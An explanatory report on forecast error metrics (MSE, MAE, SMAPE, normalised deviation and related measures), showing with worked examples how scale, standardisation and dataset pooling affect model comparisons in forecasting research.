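# Forecast error metrics and scale: MSE, MAE, SMAPE and normalised deviation in comparisons across datasets

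## What does it mean for a forecast error metric to depend on scale?

A forecast error metric summarises in one number how far a set of forecasts was from the actual values. Researchers use these metrics to rank forecasting models, and companies use them to choose models for decisions such as stock orders or power purchases. Four common metrics are mean squared error (MSE), mean absolute error (MAE), symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) and normalised deviation (ND). MAE has the units of the data and MSE has those units squared, so converting the data from dollars to yen changes both, even though the forecasts are no better or worse. SMAPE and ND divide an error by a quantity in the same units, so the units cancel and the conversion doesn't change them. Forecasters therefore call MSE and MAE scale-dependent, and SMAPE and ND scale-invariant, scale-independent or scale-free.

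The distinction matters when there is more than one series to forecast, because the same error can be good for one series and bad for another. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) gives the example of an MAE of 10, which is presumably quite good for a series with an average value of 1,000 but very bad for one with an average value of 1.

### The parts of a forecast evaluation

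A time series is one quantity recorded at successive moments, such as a building's hourly electricity use. A dataset is a collection of series. The forecast origin is the last moment whose value the forecaster knows, and the horizon is the number of time steps after it that the model has to predict. The four metrics score point forecasts, which give a single predicted number for each step. A model that predicts a probability distribution can also be scored if the distribution is first reduced to one number. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), an epidemic-forecasting study, uses the median.

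The error at one step is the actual value minus the forecast, as in Hyndman and Koehler (2006), *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Some authors subtract the other way round, but this doesn't change any of the four metrics, because each squares the error or takes its absolute value.

A forecast of one series from one origin gives only one error to average for each step of the horizon, and those errors may reflect something peculiar to that stretch of time. Evaluators therefore often move the origin forward and forecast again, which is called rolling-origin evaluation. Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025) slid a window along each series one step at a time in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, a study of whether an outsider can work out whose data trained a forecasting model. The model received 100 past values and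 predicted the next 20, so a series of 15,000 values yielded 14,881 windows.

Evaluators also divide the data into three parts. The model learns its parameters from the training set, the researcher uses the validation set to choose settings or decide when to stop training, and the test set supplies the final score. Evaluators hold data back because a model can fit known data very closely and still predict new data badly, which *Forecast Evaluation Methods*, a chapter in the textbook *Principles of Data Science*, calls overfitting.

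Forecasting data is usually split by time, with the latest values as the test set. Johansson and colleagues instead split theirs by person or household, with 20 in each of the three sets, so that nobody's data appeared in both training and test. Their electricity data kept households with average readings from 200 to 2,000, so the test households could easily use more or less electricity than the training households. MAE would then differ between the two sets even for a model that had learned nothing specific to its training households.

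### Four formulas and one small example

Write yₜ for the actual value at step t, ŷₜ for the forecast, n for the number of errors, and Σ for a sum over all of them. Then:

- MSE = (1/n) Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)²
- MAE = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ|
- SMAPE = (1/n) Σ [ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / (|yₜ| + |ŷₜ|) ]
- ND = Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / Σ |yₜ|

SMAPE divides at every step and then averages the results. ND sums the absolute errors, sums the absolute actual values, and divides once. Since both sums run over the same n steps, ND also equals MAE divided by the average absolute actual value.

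Suppose a model forecasts a small office's electricity use, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), for five hours.

| Hour | Actual | Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | SMAPE term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 10/50 = 0.20 |
| 3 | 33 | 27 | 6 | 36 | 6/60 = 0.10 |
| 4 | 45 | 55 | 10 | 100 | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0/80 = 0.00 |
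| Sum | 150 | 160 | 30 | 252 | 0.60 |

Dividing the last three sums by five gives an MAE of 6 kWh, an MSE of 50.4 kWh² and a SMAPE of 0.12. ND is 30/150, or 0.20. Many papers also report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of MSE, which has the same units as the data. Here it is about 7.1 kWh.

SMAPE and ND both express error relative to the size of the data, yet for the same forecasts SMAPE is 0.12 and ND is 0.20. Most of the gap arises because SMAPE's denominator includes the forecast as well as the actual value, which roughly doubles the divisor. Dividing the total error of 30 by the sum of all actual values and forecasts, 310, would give 0.097. SMAPE is somewhat higher than that because it divides the error hour by hour, so the 4 kWh miss in the quiet first hour counts as much as the 10 kWh miss in the second. A SMAPE from one paper is therefore not comparable with an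 ND from another.

The SMAPE formula above, which Johansson and colleagues use, gives scores between 0 and 1. The textbook version has an extra factor of 2, and Hewamalage and colleagues give one with a factor of 200, so the same five forecasts would score 0.24 or 24. This report converts scores from those versions to the 0-to-1 form. ND is also called the weighted mean absolute percentage error (WMAPE), as in the epidemic study, or WAPE, the common name in sales forecasting.

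### Multiplication and addition

A forecast error metric depends on scale if its value changes when every actual value and every forecast is multiplied by the same positive number c. This multiplies each error by c, because cy − cŷ = c(y − ŷ). MAE averages the absolute errors, so it is also multiplied by c. MSE averages the squared errors, so it is multiplied by c². SMAPE and ND don't change, because c appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

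The addition test adds the same number to every actual value and every forecast. The errors do not change, because (y + a) − (ŷ + a) = y − ŷ, so MSE and MAE do not change either. SMAPE and ND keep the same numerators, but their denominators change, so their values generally change.

The table shows both tests for the office. Multiplying by 1,000 converts kilowatt-hours to watt-hours. Adding 100 represents a new server room that uses 100 kWh every hour, a load the model predicts exactly.

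| Metric | Original data | All values × 1,000 | All values + 100 | Effect of multiplying by c | Effect of adding a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 50.4 | 50,400,000 | 50.4 | Multiplies the score by c² | None |
| MAE | 6 | 6,000 | 6 | Multiplies the score by c | None |
| SMAPE | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.023 | None | Changes the score |
| ND | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.046 | None | Changes the score |

Each family of metrics fails the test that the other passes, but failing one is not necessarily a defect. SMAPE and ND measure error relative to the level of a series, its distance from zero, and not relative to how much the series varies. With the server room running, ND falls from 0.20 to 0.046 although the model misses by the same number of kilowatt-hours. The lower figure correctly reflects the smaller share of the electricity bill that the forecast gets wrong, since the bill is now much larger,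 but the model follows the variation in the office's electricity use no better than before.

ND and SMAPE divide the error by the size of the values, which makes sense only if zero means none of the quantity. Zero kilowatt-hours is no electricity, but zero degrees Celsius is only the freezing point of water. If the actual temperature is 10 °C and the forecast is 12 °C, ND is 2/10, or 0.20. In kelvins the temperatures are 283.15 and 285.15, and ND drops to 0.007. Converting to Fahrenheit multiplies and adds, so it changes all four metrics. The MAE rises from 2 to 3.6, and ND falls from 0.20 to 0.072.

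The textbook chapter therefore advises against SMAPE for Celsius readings, and Hewamalage and colleagues restrict percentage measures to data with a meaningful zero. Slides from a 2026 forecasting workshop by DHIS2, a health-data software project, add that, for the older, unsymmetric percentage error, every value should also be well above zero.

Researchers can run into the addition problem without noticing, because many of them subtract a series' average before training a model on it. Subtracting 30, the average of the five actual values, from the office data raises SMAPE from 0.12 to 0.47 and ND from 0.20 to 0.54. SMAPE and ND computed on such data measure error relative to the transformed values rather than actual electricity use. Johansson and colleagues trained their models on rescaled data but reported their scores in the original units, which avoids this problem. Mean absolute scaled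 error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed, passes both tests because it divides by the error of a simple forecast.

### Scale over a time step, a series or a dataset

Hewamalage and colleagues sort metrics that divide by the scale of the data according to whether the divisor comes from one time step, one series or all the series in a dataset. SMAPE has a separate divisor for each time step, and in the office example these run from 20 in the first hour to 100 in the fourth. Hewamalage and colleagues class WAPE as a per-series metric, with one divisor, 150, for all five hours of the office example. They reserve the name ND for the same calculation with the sums running over every series in the dataset.

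Suppose a second building, a factory, uses 3,000 kWh in the same five hours and its forecasts miss by 150 kWh in total. Alone, the office has an ND of 0.20 and the factory an ND of 0.05. Pooling the two gives (30 + 150)/(150 + 3,000), or 0.057, which is close to the factory's score. *Phorecaster365* (2026), on pharmaceutical sales forecasting, warns that the average of separate series scores (here 0.125) is a different statistic from the pooled score.

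Pooled ND is scale-invariant, and so passes the multiplication test, only when the same constant multiplies all the data. Suppose the office's meter reports in watt-hours while the factory's still reports in kilowatt-hours. The office's total error becomes 30,000 and its total consumption 150,000. Each building's own ND is unchanged, and so is SMAPE, but the pooled ND rises from 0.057 to 0.197, close to the office's ND and far from the factory's.

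| Divisor comes from | Example | Rescaling that leaves the score unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| One time step | SMAPE | Each time step by its own constant |
| One series | ND of a single series (WAPE) | Each series by its own constant |
| A whole dataset | Pooled ND | Every series by the same constant |

Hewamalage and colleagues give a historical explanation for the move towards larger scopes. Forecasters used to treat each series as its own dataset, so a divisor for each step or each series was enough. Researchers now train single models on thousands of series and compare them over many datasets. A divisor for the whole dataset avoids some of the problems that arise when one step or one series has a tiny total.

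According to the tutorial, Chen and colleagues (2017) object that the divisor should reflect the size of the series at the time of the error, which a single constant does poorly when the series changes. If a business's sales grow tenfold over the test period, a single average is too large for the early months and too small for the late ones. The tutorial also notes that dividing by a series' mean does not fix scaling problems in data with strong trends.

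A reader cannot tell from the abbreviation ND which values a paper has summed over. Johansson and colleagues write the formula for one forecast window, which is narrower than a whole series, and sum over the steps of the horizon and the variables that the model predicts together. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), on adapting language models to time series, also sums over one horizon. Readers therefore need to check the limits of the sums before comparing two published ND scores.

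### "Scale-invariant" and "scale-sensitive"

Most of the literature classifies metrics by whether their values change when the data and forecasts are multiplied by the same constant. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026), a study of how data preparation affects model rankings, calls MSE, RMSE and MAE scale-dependent and SMAPE scale-independent. The epidemic study also calls normalised deviation (ND) scale-independent, though it uses another name for the metric, and the paper on language models introduces ND to achieve scale-invariance.

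Johansson and colleagues are an exception because they use the terms inconsistently. They call SMAPE scale-invariant when they introduce their attack methods, and they refer to "the scale-invariant SMAPE and ND" in their results. But in the passage that defines both formulas, they write of "these scale-sensitive metrics" and recommend them as more informative indicators of overfitting. Here "scale-sensitive" most plausibly means that the metrics take the size of the data into account, since the preceding sentence describes SMAPE and ND as measuring errors relative to the magnitude of the true values. (This description is slightly inaccurate for SMAPE, whose divisor also contains the forecast.) A reader who knows only the usual meaning would think the phrase refers to MSE and MAE, and would come away with the opposite recommendation.

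In both SMAPE and normalised deviation, multiplying the forecasts and the actual values by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, because the factor cancels. "Scale-adjusted" would have expressed the intended meaning without contradicting the formulas. Where a paper's wording is unclear, multiplying a few of its forecasts and actual values by ten and recomputing the score is a quicker way to check whether the metric depends on scale than interpreting the label.

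## When can MSE and MAE be compared across series and datasets?

A forecaster can compare or average MSE and MAE scores directly when every error has the same unit and an error of a given size matters equally wherever it occurs. Forecasts for one building or twenty similar ones meet that condition, but forecasts for a collection of exchange rates, road traffic and electricity readings do not. Machine-learning researchers usually rescale every series in such a collection before computing the errors. This removes the units, but it also makes each score depend on how much the series varied in the training data, so a poor forecast can score well on some series.

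### One series, or several in the same unit

Scale dependence doesn't affect which of two models scores better on the same series, because a change of units multiplies both models' scores by the same factor. MAE is also easy to interpret as the average size of the error in the units of the data, which *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives as its particular advantage. An office manager who knows that the forecasts miss by 6 kWh an hour on average can decide how much spare power to arrange, whereas a SMAPE of 0.12 would not help with that decision.

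With several series in the same unit, MAE gives more weight to the larger ones, which is sometimes what the forecaster needs. Suppose an electricity supplier loses 20 cents on every kilowatt-hour it forecasts wrongly. Over ten forecasts for two buildings, an office's errors total 30 kWh and cost $6, while a factory's total 150 kWh and cost $30. The MAE is 18 kWh, and multiplying it by ten forecasts and 20 cents gives the supplier's actual loss of $36. Halving the factory's errors would save $15 and halving the office's only $3, so a metric that weighted the buildings equally could lead the supplier to choose the wrong model. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) makes a similar point about inventory, where a company loses money through excess stock or missed sales and percentage errors have no obvious connection to either.

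Averaging MAE across series reflects the losses from forecast errors only if a unit of error costs the same in every series. A shop that forecasts unit sales of phones and phone cases should multiply each error by the product's cost before averaging, because one phone too many ties up far more money than one case too many. MAE also treats a forecast that is 10 too high like one that is 10 too low, so it matches the losses only if surplus and shortage cost about the same.

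### What squaring does to large errors

An error of 10 counts ten times as much as an error of 1 in MAE and a hundred times as much in MSE. The office forecasts missed by 10 kWh in two of the five hours, and those two hours account for 67% of the total absolute error and 79% of the squared error.

The emphasis on large errors suits cases where the damage grows faster than the error. Armstrong and Collopy mention droughts and hurricanes, power shortages, and cash shortfalls at a financially weak company, and suggest that RMSE might be appropriate in such cases if differences in scale are not a problem. However, a single failure can dominate the average. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained more than 3,500 neural networks on 14 datasets and repeated each final training run with three random seeds. On a dataset of daily exchange rates, the model TimeMixer failed to converge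 properly. Its average MAE was 31.5 and its average MSE 33,705, while the four other models had MSEs between 0.70 and 0.78. TimeMixer's best run had an MSE of 1.40, so the high average came from one or two bad runs.

Squaring errors gives larger series even more weight. If a model makes errors of 5% on two series and one series is a thousand times larger, the larger series contributes a thousand times as much to MAE and a million times as much to MSE. RMSE, which takes the square root after averaging over all the series, ranks models exactly as MSE does, because a larger number always has a larger square root.

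### A small series next to a large one

Suppose a shop takes in about $1,000 a day (series A) and a gumball machine takes in about $1 a day (series B). Model X's forecasts are off by $50 on A and $0.10 on B, while model Y's are off by $45 on A and $0.90 on B. Relative to the size of the data, X is off by 5% and 10%, and Y by 4.5% and 90%.

The pooled MAE is (50 + 0.1)/2 = 25.05 for X and (45 + 0.9)/2 = 22.95 for Y. Y ranks first because its MAE is $5 lower on the shop (A), even though its MAE on the gumball machine (B) is nine times as large as X's. B could reverse the ranking only if Y's MAE there exceeded X's by more than $5, and even a model that always forecast zero for the gumball machine would add only about $1 of error.

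If the owner cares about total dollars, Y is correctly ranked first, because its errors add up to $45.90 a day and X's add up to $50.10. If the question is which model forecasts better in general, the result is close to useless, because it depends on one series.

It also depends on the currency, for example if the gumball machine is in another country and the analyst leaves its takings in local money. The table uses round exchange rates of 20 pesos and 150 yen to the dollar.

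| Currency of series B | MAE of X | MAE of Y | MSE of X | MSE of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 25.05 | 22.95 | 1,250 | 1,013 |
| Pesos | 26 | 31.5 | 1,252 | 1,175 |
| Yen | 32.5 | 90 | 1,363 | 10,125 |

Y has the lower MSE and MAE in dollars, and X has the lower MSE and MAE in yen. In pesos the two metrics disagree, because MSE gives even more weight to the shop than MAE does. MAE switches from Y to X once a dollar buys more than 6.25 units of the local currency, and MSE switches at about 24.4. The forecasts are the same in every row. If everything is converted to one currency, the ranking no longer depends on which currency is chosen, because changing it multiplies all the errors by the same number. Series with no common unit, such as one in dollars and one in degrees, can't be converted this way.

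### RMSE across series in older forecasting research

Forecasters long used RMSE to compare methods across series, even though they knew it depends on the units of the data. In a survey published in 1982, Robert Carbone and J. Scott Armstrong asked 145 forecasting experts which error measure they preferred for drawing general conclusions about the accuracy of forecasting methods. Armstrong and Collopy report that practitioners chose RMSE more often than any other measure, and that academics preferred it even more strongly. Only 2% of the experts preferred Theil's U2, which has no units because it divides a model's RMSE by the RMSE of a forecast that repeats the last value.

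In the M-Competition, a 1982 contest, researchers ran many forecasting methods on 1,001 series. Arnold Zellner argued in 1986 that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. Two years later, Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and found that just five of the series largely determined the RMSE rankings.

Armstrong and Collopy then tested how stable such rankings are. They drew five separate groups of 18 annual series from the same competition, ranked 11 forecasting methods on each group, and measured how well the rankings agreed. They did the same with five groups of about 20 quarterly series and 13 methods. A correlation of 1 means that every group produced the same order, and 0 means that the orders were unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.20 for rankings by RMSE, 0.50 for mean absolute percentage error, and 0.70 for the share of forecasts on which a method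 beats simply repeating the last observed value. By their calculation, an analyst using RMSE would need 170 series to get the statistical significance that this share gave with 18.

However, for forecasts six years ahead, the RMSE rankings agreed better (0.54) than those of the percentage error (0.30). The study also left out MAE, so it can't show how much of the harm came from unequal scales and how much from squaring. It used only economic and demographic series, with one forecast origin for each. Still, together with Chatfield's five series, it is strong evidence against comparing methods by RMSE on raw series of very different scales.

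### Standardising each series first

Machine-learning researchers kept MSE and MAE but rescaled the data. The most common procedure comes from long-horizon forecasting, in which a model predicts hundreds of steps at once. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) describes it. Researchers train the model on the earliest 60% or 70% of the data. For each series, they compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training part, then subtract μ from every value and divide by σ, including in the validation and test data. The model forecasts the standardised values for horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and the researchers compute MSE and MAE on the standardised scale.

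A little algebra shows what this does to the scores. The standardised actual value is (y − μ)/σ and the standardised forecast is (ŷ − μ)/σ. When one is subtracted from the other, μ cancels:

(y − μ)/σ − (ŷ − μ)/σ = (y − ŷ)/σ

Standardising a series divides every forecast error by σ, the standard deviation of the series' training data. The standardised MAE is therefore the ordinary MAE divided by σ, and the standardised MSE is the ordinary MSE divided by σ². For a dataset with many series, the published figure is the average of these ratios.

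A series' standardised scores do not change when the series is multiplied by a nonzero constant or has a constant added to it. For example, converting a series to yen multiplies its errors and σ by the same number, and converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit also leaves the scores unchanged.

In the two-series example, suppose the standard deviation in the training data was $100 for the shop's takings and $0.50 for the gumball machine's. After standardisation, X's errors are 0.5 and 0.2, and Y's are 0.45 and 1.8. The standardised MAE is 0.35 for X and 1.125 for Y, so X now has the lower error, whatever the currency.

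Dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights of the series but doesn't make them neutral. Each series' error is now weighted by 1/σ in MAE and 1/σ² in MSE, where σ is the series' standard deviation in the training data. If the shop's takings had a standard deviation of only $2, X would score 12.6 and Y 12.15, so Y would win again. The weighting is also a problem for the electricity supplier, because an error of one standard deviation counts the same for the smallest client as for the largest in the standard Electricity benchmark, which contains the hourly consumption of 321 clients. A reader can't convert the published average back into kilowatt-hours without each client's error and σ.

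Many forecasting models also normalise their own inputs, which is easy to confuse with this step. The model subtracts the mean of the recent values it receives, often divides by their standard deviation, and reverses the operation after forecasting. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) specifies that its forecasts return to the common scale before they are compared with the actual values. The published MSE is therefore still divided by the training variance, even when the model normalises each window separately.

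### What a score of 1 means

A standardised MSE of 1 means that the average squared error equals the variance of the training data. Always predicting the training mean would score exactly 1 on the training data, because the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. On that data, a score below 1 therefore means that the forecasts are better than predicting the mean, and a score of 0.2 means that they explain 80% of the variance. These interpretations may not hold on test data, where the mean and variance can differ.

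On test data that reading holds only if the test period resembles the training period. In general, always predicting the training mean gives

MSE = [test variance + (test mean − training mean)²] / training variance

which can be far from 1 in either direction. The figure is also different for MAE. For data with a normal distribution, the training mean gives a standardised MAE of about 0.80, since the average distance from the mean is smaller than the standard deviation.

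Some sensible forecasts score above 1. Ait Yahia and colleagues computed a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from the same time on the previous day, for the Traffic dataset of road sensors. Its MSE was 1.217 at a horizon of 96 hours. The error includes variation in the repeated value as well as in the new one. If the two were uncorrelated, the squared error would average twice the variance, for a score of 2. The repeated value beats the plain average only when its correlation with the new value is above 0.5. Road use on a Saturday is very different from road use on a Friday, so copying the previous day is a weak forecast for this dataset.

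### Trends and random walks

Standardised MSE can mislead most easily when a series does not stay around one level. If a series rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 during training, with random fluctuations of standard deviation 5 around the line, the variance of the training data is about 858, nearly all of it from the rise. A model that extends the line correctly but cannot predict the fluctuations has an MSE of 25 on the original scale and a standardised MSE of 25/858, or 0.029. Without the trend, the same fluctuations and errors would give a standardised MSE of 1, about 34 times as high.

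A bad model also gets a seemingly good score on this series. A standardised MSE of 0.5 corresponds to a typical error of about 21, four times the size of the fluctuations. If the test period continues the rise from 100 to 125, always predicting the training mean scores 4.6, so a score of 1 no longer means that a model is only as good as that baseline.

Scores can also be misleadingly high. Suppose a series has a standard deviation of 1 during training and 3 in the test period, with the same mean. A model that explains three quarters of the test variance still has an MSE of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, which looks like a failure.

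Random walks combine several of these effects. In a random walk each value equals the previous one plus a random step that averages zero. Repeating the last value is then the best possible forecast, as Hewamalage and colleagues explain, and a model that appears to beat it has been lucky. Write s² for the variance of one step. The error after h steps has variance hs². During T steps of training the walk wanders, and its variance around its own mean is on average about Ts²/6. Dividing the error variance by the training variance, and averaging over a horizon of H steps, gives an expected score of roughly

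3(H + 1)/T

The score depends on the horizon and the length of the training data, but not on the size of the steps. Doubling the training history would roughly halve the score without any gain in forecasting skill.

Exchange rates behave much like this. The Exchange dataset, which long-horizon studies have used for years, has daily exchange rates for eight countries over 7,588 days, of which about 5,300 are for training. The formula gives an MSE of 0.055 for a horizon of 96 days and 0.41 for 720 days. Ait Yahia and colleagues measured 0.081 and 0.810 for repeating the last value. These are up to about twice the formula's values, which is not surprising with only eight currencies and one period of history. The formula still explains why repeating the last value can give an MSE far below 1.

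The MSEs below, from their experiments at a horizon of 96 steps, show what happens when a reader compares them across datasets. The simple forecast repeats the last value for Exchange and the previous day's values for the other datasets. The fitted model is linear, with 69,120 parameters.

| Dataset | Simple forecast | Fitted linear model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 0.081 | 0.084 | 4% higher |
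| Electricity | 0.321 | 0.133 | 59% lower |
| Weather | 0.317 | 0.168 | 47% lower |
| Traffic | 1.217 | 0.385 | 68% lower |

The linear model has its lowest raw error on Exchange and its highest on Traffic, but it beats a trivial baseline forecast by the widest margin on Traffic and does not beat it on Exchange.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) had found the same thing earlier. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* compared a forecast that repeats the last value with five models built on the Transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. On Exchange, repeating the last value gave the lowest error at every horizon. At 96 days its MSE was 0.081, against 0.148 for the best Transformer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Transformers had fitted sudden random changes in the training data and so predicted trends that did not occur. Because repeating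 the last value does so well on Exchange, *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced the widely used model PatchTST, did not include it among its eight datasets.

DLinear, one of Zeng and colleagues' linear models, tied with the last-value forecast on this dataset at 96 days and beat it at 720 days, with an error of 0.643 against 0.823. But the test period has only about 1,500 days, enough for two separate 720-day stretches, so a lucky guess about the direction of a few currencies could produce a gap of that size. At the same horizon, Ait Yahia and colleagues' linear model lost to the last-value forecast, with an error of 0.916 against 0.810. In Brigato and colleagues' experiments, the four models that trained properly on Exchange had average errors between 0.70 and 0.78 over the four horizons, even after a search for good settings. The last-value forecast averaged 0.34 over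 the same horizons in Zeng and colleagues' results. The two sets of results come from different code, so the exact ratio between them is not reliable, but a reader who saw only the scores near 0.7 would take them for moderate success.

Recent studies of the US and Canadian dollars found similar results. In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), four machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees all failed to outperform the random walk on a statistical test of forecast accuracy. *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) adds signals from central-bank news, but none of its machine-learning models beat the no-change forecast for the level of the exchange rate at any horizon. The models' scores looked impressive until the researchers compared them with those of the no-change forecast, though the gap narrowed at longer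 horizons.

### Who still scores this way, and the arguments about it

Papers that propose new long-horizon models still usually report standardised MSE and MAE. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, trace the convention to the 2021 paper on Informer, which also set the datasets and horizons that later papers copied. *STELLA* (2025), which adapts language models to forecasting, and *LagNet* (2026) both state that they standardise each series using only the training data. *MSAR* (2026) reports MSE and MAE on the same family of datasets, including Exchange.

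Benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models, which must forecast series they have never seen, have mostly moved away from MSE and MAE. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the metrics of a dozen benchmarks. Among those from 2025 and 2026, TSFM-Bench uses MAE and MSE, while fev-bench, BOOM, Impermanent and TS-Arena use MASE, which divides a model's error by that of a naive or seasonal naive forecast. LiveHouse-TS scores models on data that did not exist when they made their forecasts. It uses RMSE on standardised series, a percentage error and a score for probability distributions.

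Wen and colleagues standardise the data to make error magnitudes comparable across datasets. This removes the units, so a river's flow in cubic feet doesn't dominate a wave height in metres. But standardised MSEs can still differ greatly in size between datasets. In the experiments of Brigato and colleagues, DLinear's MSE was 0.008 on a dataset of benzene concentrations and 4.59 on one of brain signals, so the brain signals would count hundreds of times as much in a plain average. Wen and colleagues' main table avoids this problem because it reports average ranks, win rates and a chess-style rating instead of an average of the errors.

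*LagNet* and *MSAR* report both metrics because MSE gives more weight to large errors and MAE shows the absolute error, which is a fair reason. *MSAR* also credits MAE with "scale-consistent interpretability", but this is harder to accept when MAE is averaged over many standardised variables, because the result is no longer in the original units of any of them.

Using the same split, σ and horizons in every paper is also practical, because researchers can compare a new model with old ones without retraining the old ones. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* takes its baseline scores from earlier papers' tables, and only where those papers used the same input length and horizons. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto grant that the shared protocol improved comparability, but they object to the "metric monoculture" that came with it, in which papers compete over MSE reductions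 as small as 0.003 on a few familiar datasets and nobody can say what such a reduction improves. They also point out that MSE and MAE penalise a model for smoothing over a few outliers, even when smoothing is sensible.

MASE, which they suggest for comparisons across datasets, would help with Exchange, where readers would see at once that a model is no better than repeating the last value. It would not answer their complaint about smoothing, because it is built from the same absolute errors. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), whose TIME benchmark uses 50 fresh datasets, show a forecast with a favourable MASE of 0.662 that misses every distinctive spike in its series, and they warn that nearly flat forecasts can score well on erratic data. They also divide their scale-free scores by those of a seasonal naive forecast, because some datasets are much harder to forecast than others even after units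 are removed. The same correction would improve standardised MSE, which needs it more.

Brigato et al. (2026) call for reproducible settings and statistical tests in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, the journal version of their earlier paper. Standardisation makes the scores of two models on one dataset comparable only if the rest of the evaluation matches, and often it doesn't. The amount of past data a model receives can matter more than the choice of model. Ait Yahia and colleagues averaged the published runs of the CycleNet model on Traffic and found that its MSE fell from 0.486 with 96 hours of history to 0.406 with 720. In a comparison that gave six rival models 720 hours each, the best and worst differed by only 0.032.

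Some papers have also unintentionally scored their models on slightly different test data. Models process test windows in batches, and an error in the original Informer code discards the final batch if it is incomplete. This makes the score depend on the batch size, mostly on small datasets. Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the current code of sixteen published models in September 2026 and found that six still drop test windows by default. One of them, xPatch, does so on purpose to match older published scores, and gives the corrected results separately.

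## How does SMAPE remove scale, and what does it do near zero?

SMAPE removes scale by dividing the error at each time step by the sum of the absolute actual and forecast values. An error of 10 adds 0.005 where that sum is 2,000, and 0.5 where it is 20. For a series that stays well above zero, this makes errors in busy and quiet periods roughly comparable. When the actual value and the forecast are both close to zero, the divisor is tiny and the score barely reflects the size of the error. Forecasters designed SMAPE this way to fix problems with an older metric, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE).

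### MAPE and its two problems

MAPE divides each error by the actual value alone:

MAPE = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / |yₜ|

SMAPE for the five office forecasts is 0.247, or 24.7%. Armstrong and Collopy describe percentage errors as one way to control for scale, and a manager can understand "off by 25%" without knowing the units.

MAPE is undefined if any actual value is zero. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated data, includes one type of intermittent series. Every series of that type contains a zero, so MAPE is undefined for all of them. The other error metrics also disagreed most on this type.

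The percentage error is also asymmetric. In 1993 Spyros Makridakis, who organised the M-Competition, gave the example of an actual value of 150 and a forecast of 100, for which the percentage error is 50/150, or 0.33. If the two numbers are swapped, it rises to 50/100, or 0.50, although the forecast is still off by 50.

MAPE is symmetric in another sense, because forecasts of 50 and 150 for an actual value of 100 both score 0.50. The asymmetry matters because forecasts tend to be too high when the actual value is unusually low, which is when MAPE divides by a small number. A non-negative forecast that is too low can score at most 1, while the score for one that is too high has no upper limit. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that forecasting zero at every step therefore gives a MAPE of 100%, which is better than some real forecasts achieve.

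The effect can change which method ranks first. On another type of series in *Foundation or Formula?*, the seasonal naive forecast had the best MAPE (2.36) and TimesFM-3 the second best (2.80). For the same forecasts, AutoARIMA, a classical statistical method, had the best MASE at every series length from 48 observations upwards. MASE uses one divisor for a whole series, whereas MAPE uses a new one at every step.

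The textbook chapter *Error measures* notes that some forecasters divide by the forecast instead of the actual value, because forecasts are less often zero. This reverses the asymmetry, so a forecast that is too high can score at most 1, while the score of one that is too low has no limit. SMAPE is a compromise that uses both numbers in the denominator.

### Several formulas with one name

Rob Hyndman traces the history of SMAPE in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight. J. Scott Armstrong proposed an "adjusted MAPE" in 1985, which divided the error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. Flores published a version half as large in 1986. Makridakis proposed almost the same measure as Armstrong in 1993, without crediting him, and named it the symmetric MAPE. The 2000 report on the M3 competition used that name for a formula equivalent to Armstrong's. In an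 unpublished 2004 paper, Chen and Yang took the absolute values of the actual value and the forecast separately in the denominator.

The table gives one step's term in each version. The last column scores a forecast of −10 when the actual value is 6.

| Version | Term for one step | Possible range | Actual 6, forecast −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong 1985, M3 report 2000 | 200 × abs(y − ŷ) / (y + ŷ) | −∞ to ∞ | −800 |
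| Flores 1986 | 100 × abs(y − ŷ) / (y + ŷ) | −∞ to ∞ | −400 |
| Makridakis 1993 | 200 × abs(y − ŷ) / abs(y + ŷ) | 0 to ∞ | 800 |
| Chen and Yang 2004 | 2 × abs(y − ŷ) / (abs(y) + abs(ŷ)) | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| Hewamalage and colleagues | 200 × abs(y − ŷ) / (abs(y) + abs(ŷ)) | 0 to 200 | 200 |
| Johansson and colleagues | abs(y − ŷ) / (abs(y) + abs(ŷ)) | 0 to 1 | 1 |

Several proposers of SMAPE misstated the range of their own formulas. Armstrong gave 0 to 200, Flores an upper limit of 100, and the M3 report −200 to 200. Hyndman shows that none of these limits holds if the forecast can be negative, because y + ŷ can then be arbitrarily close to zero, with either sign.

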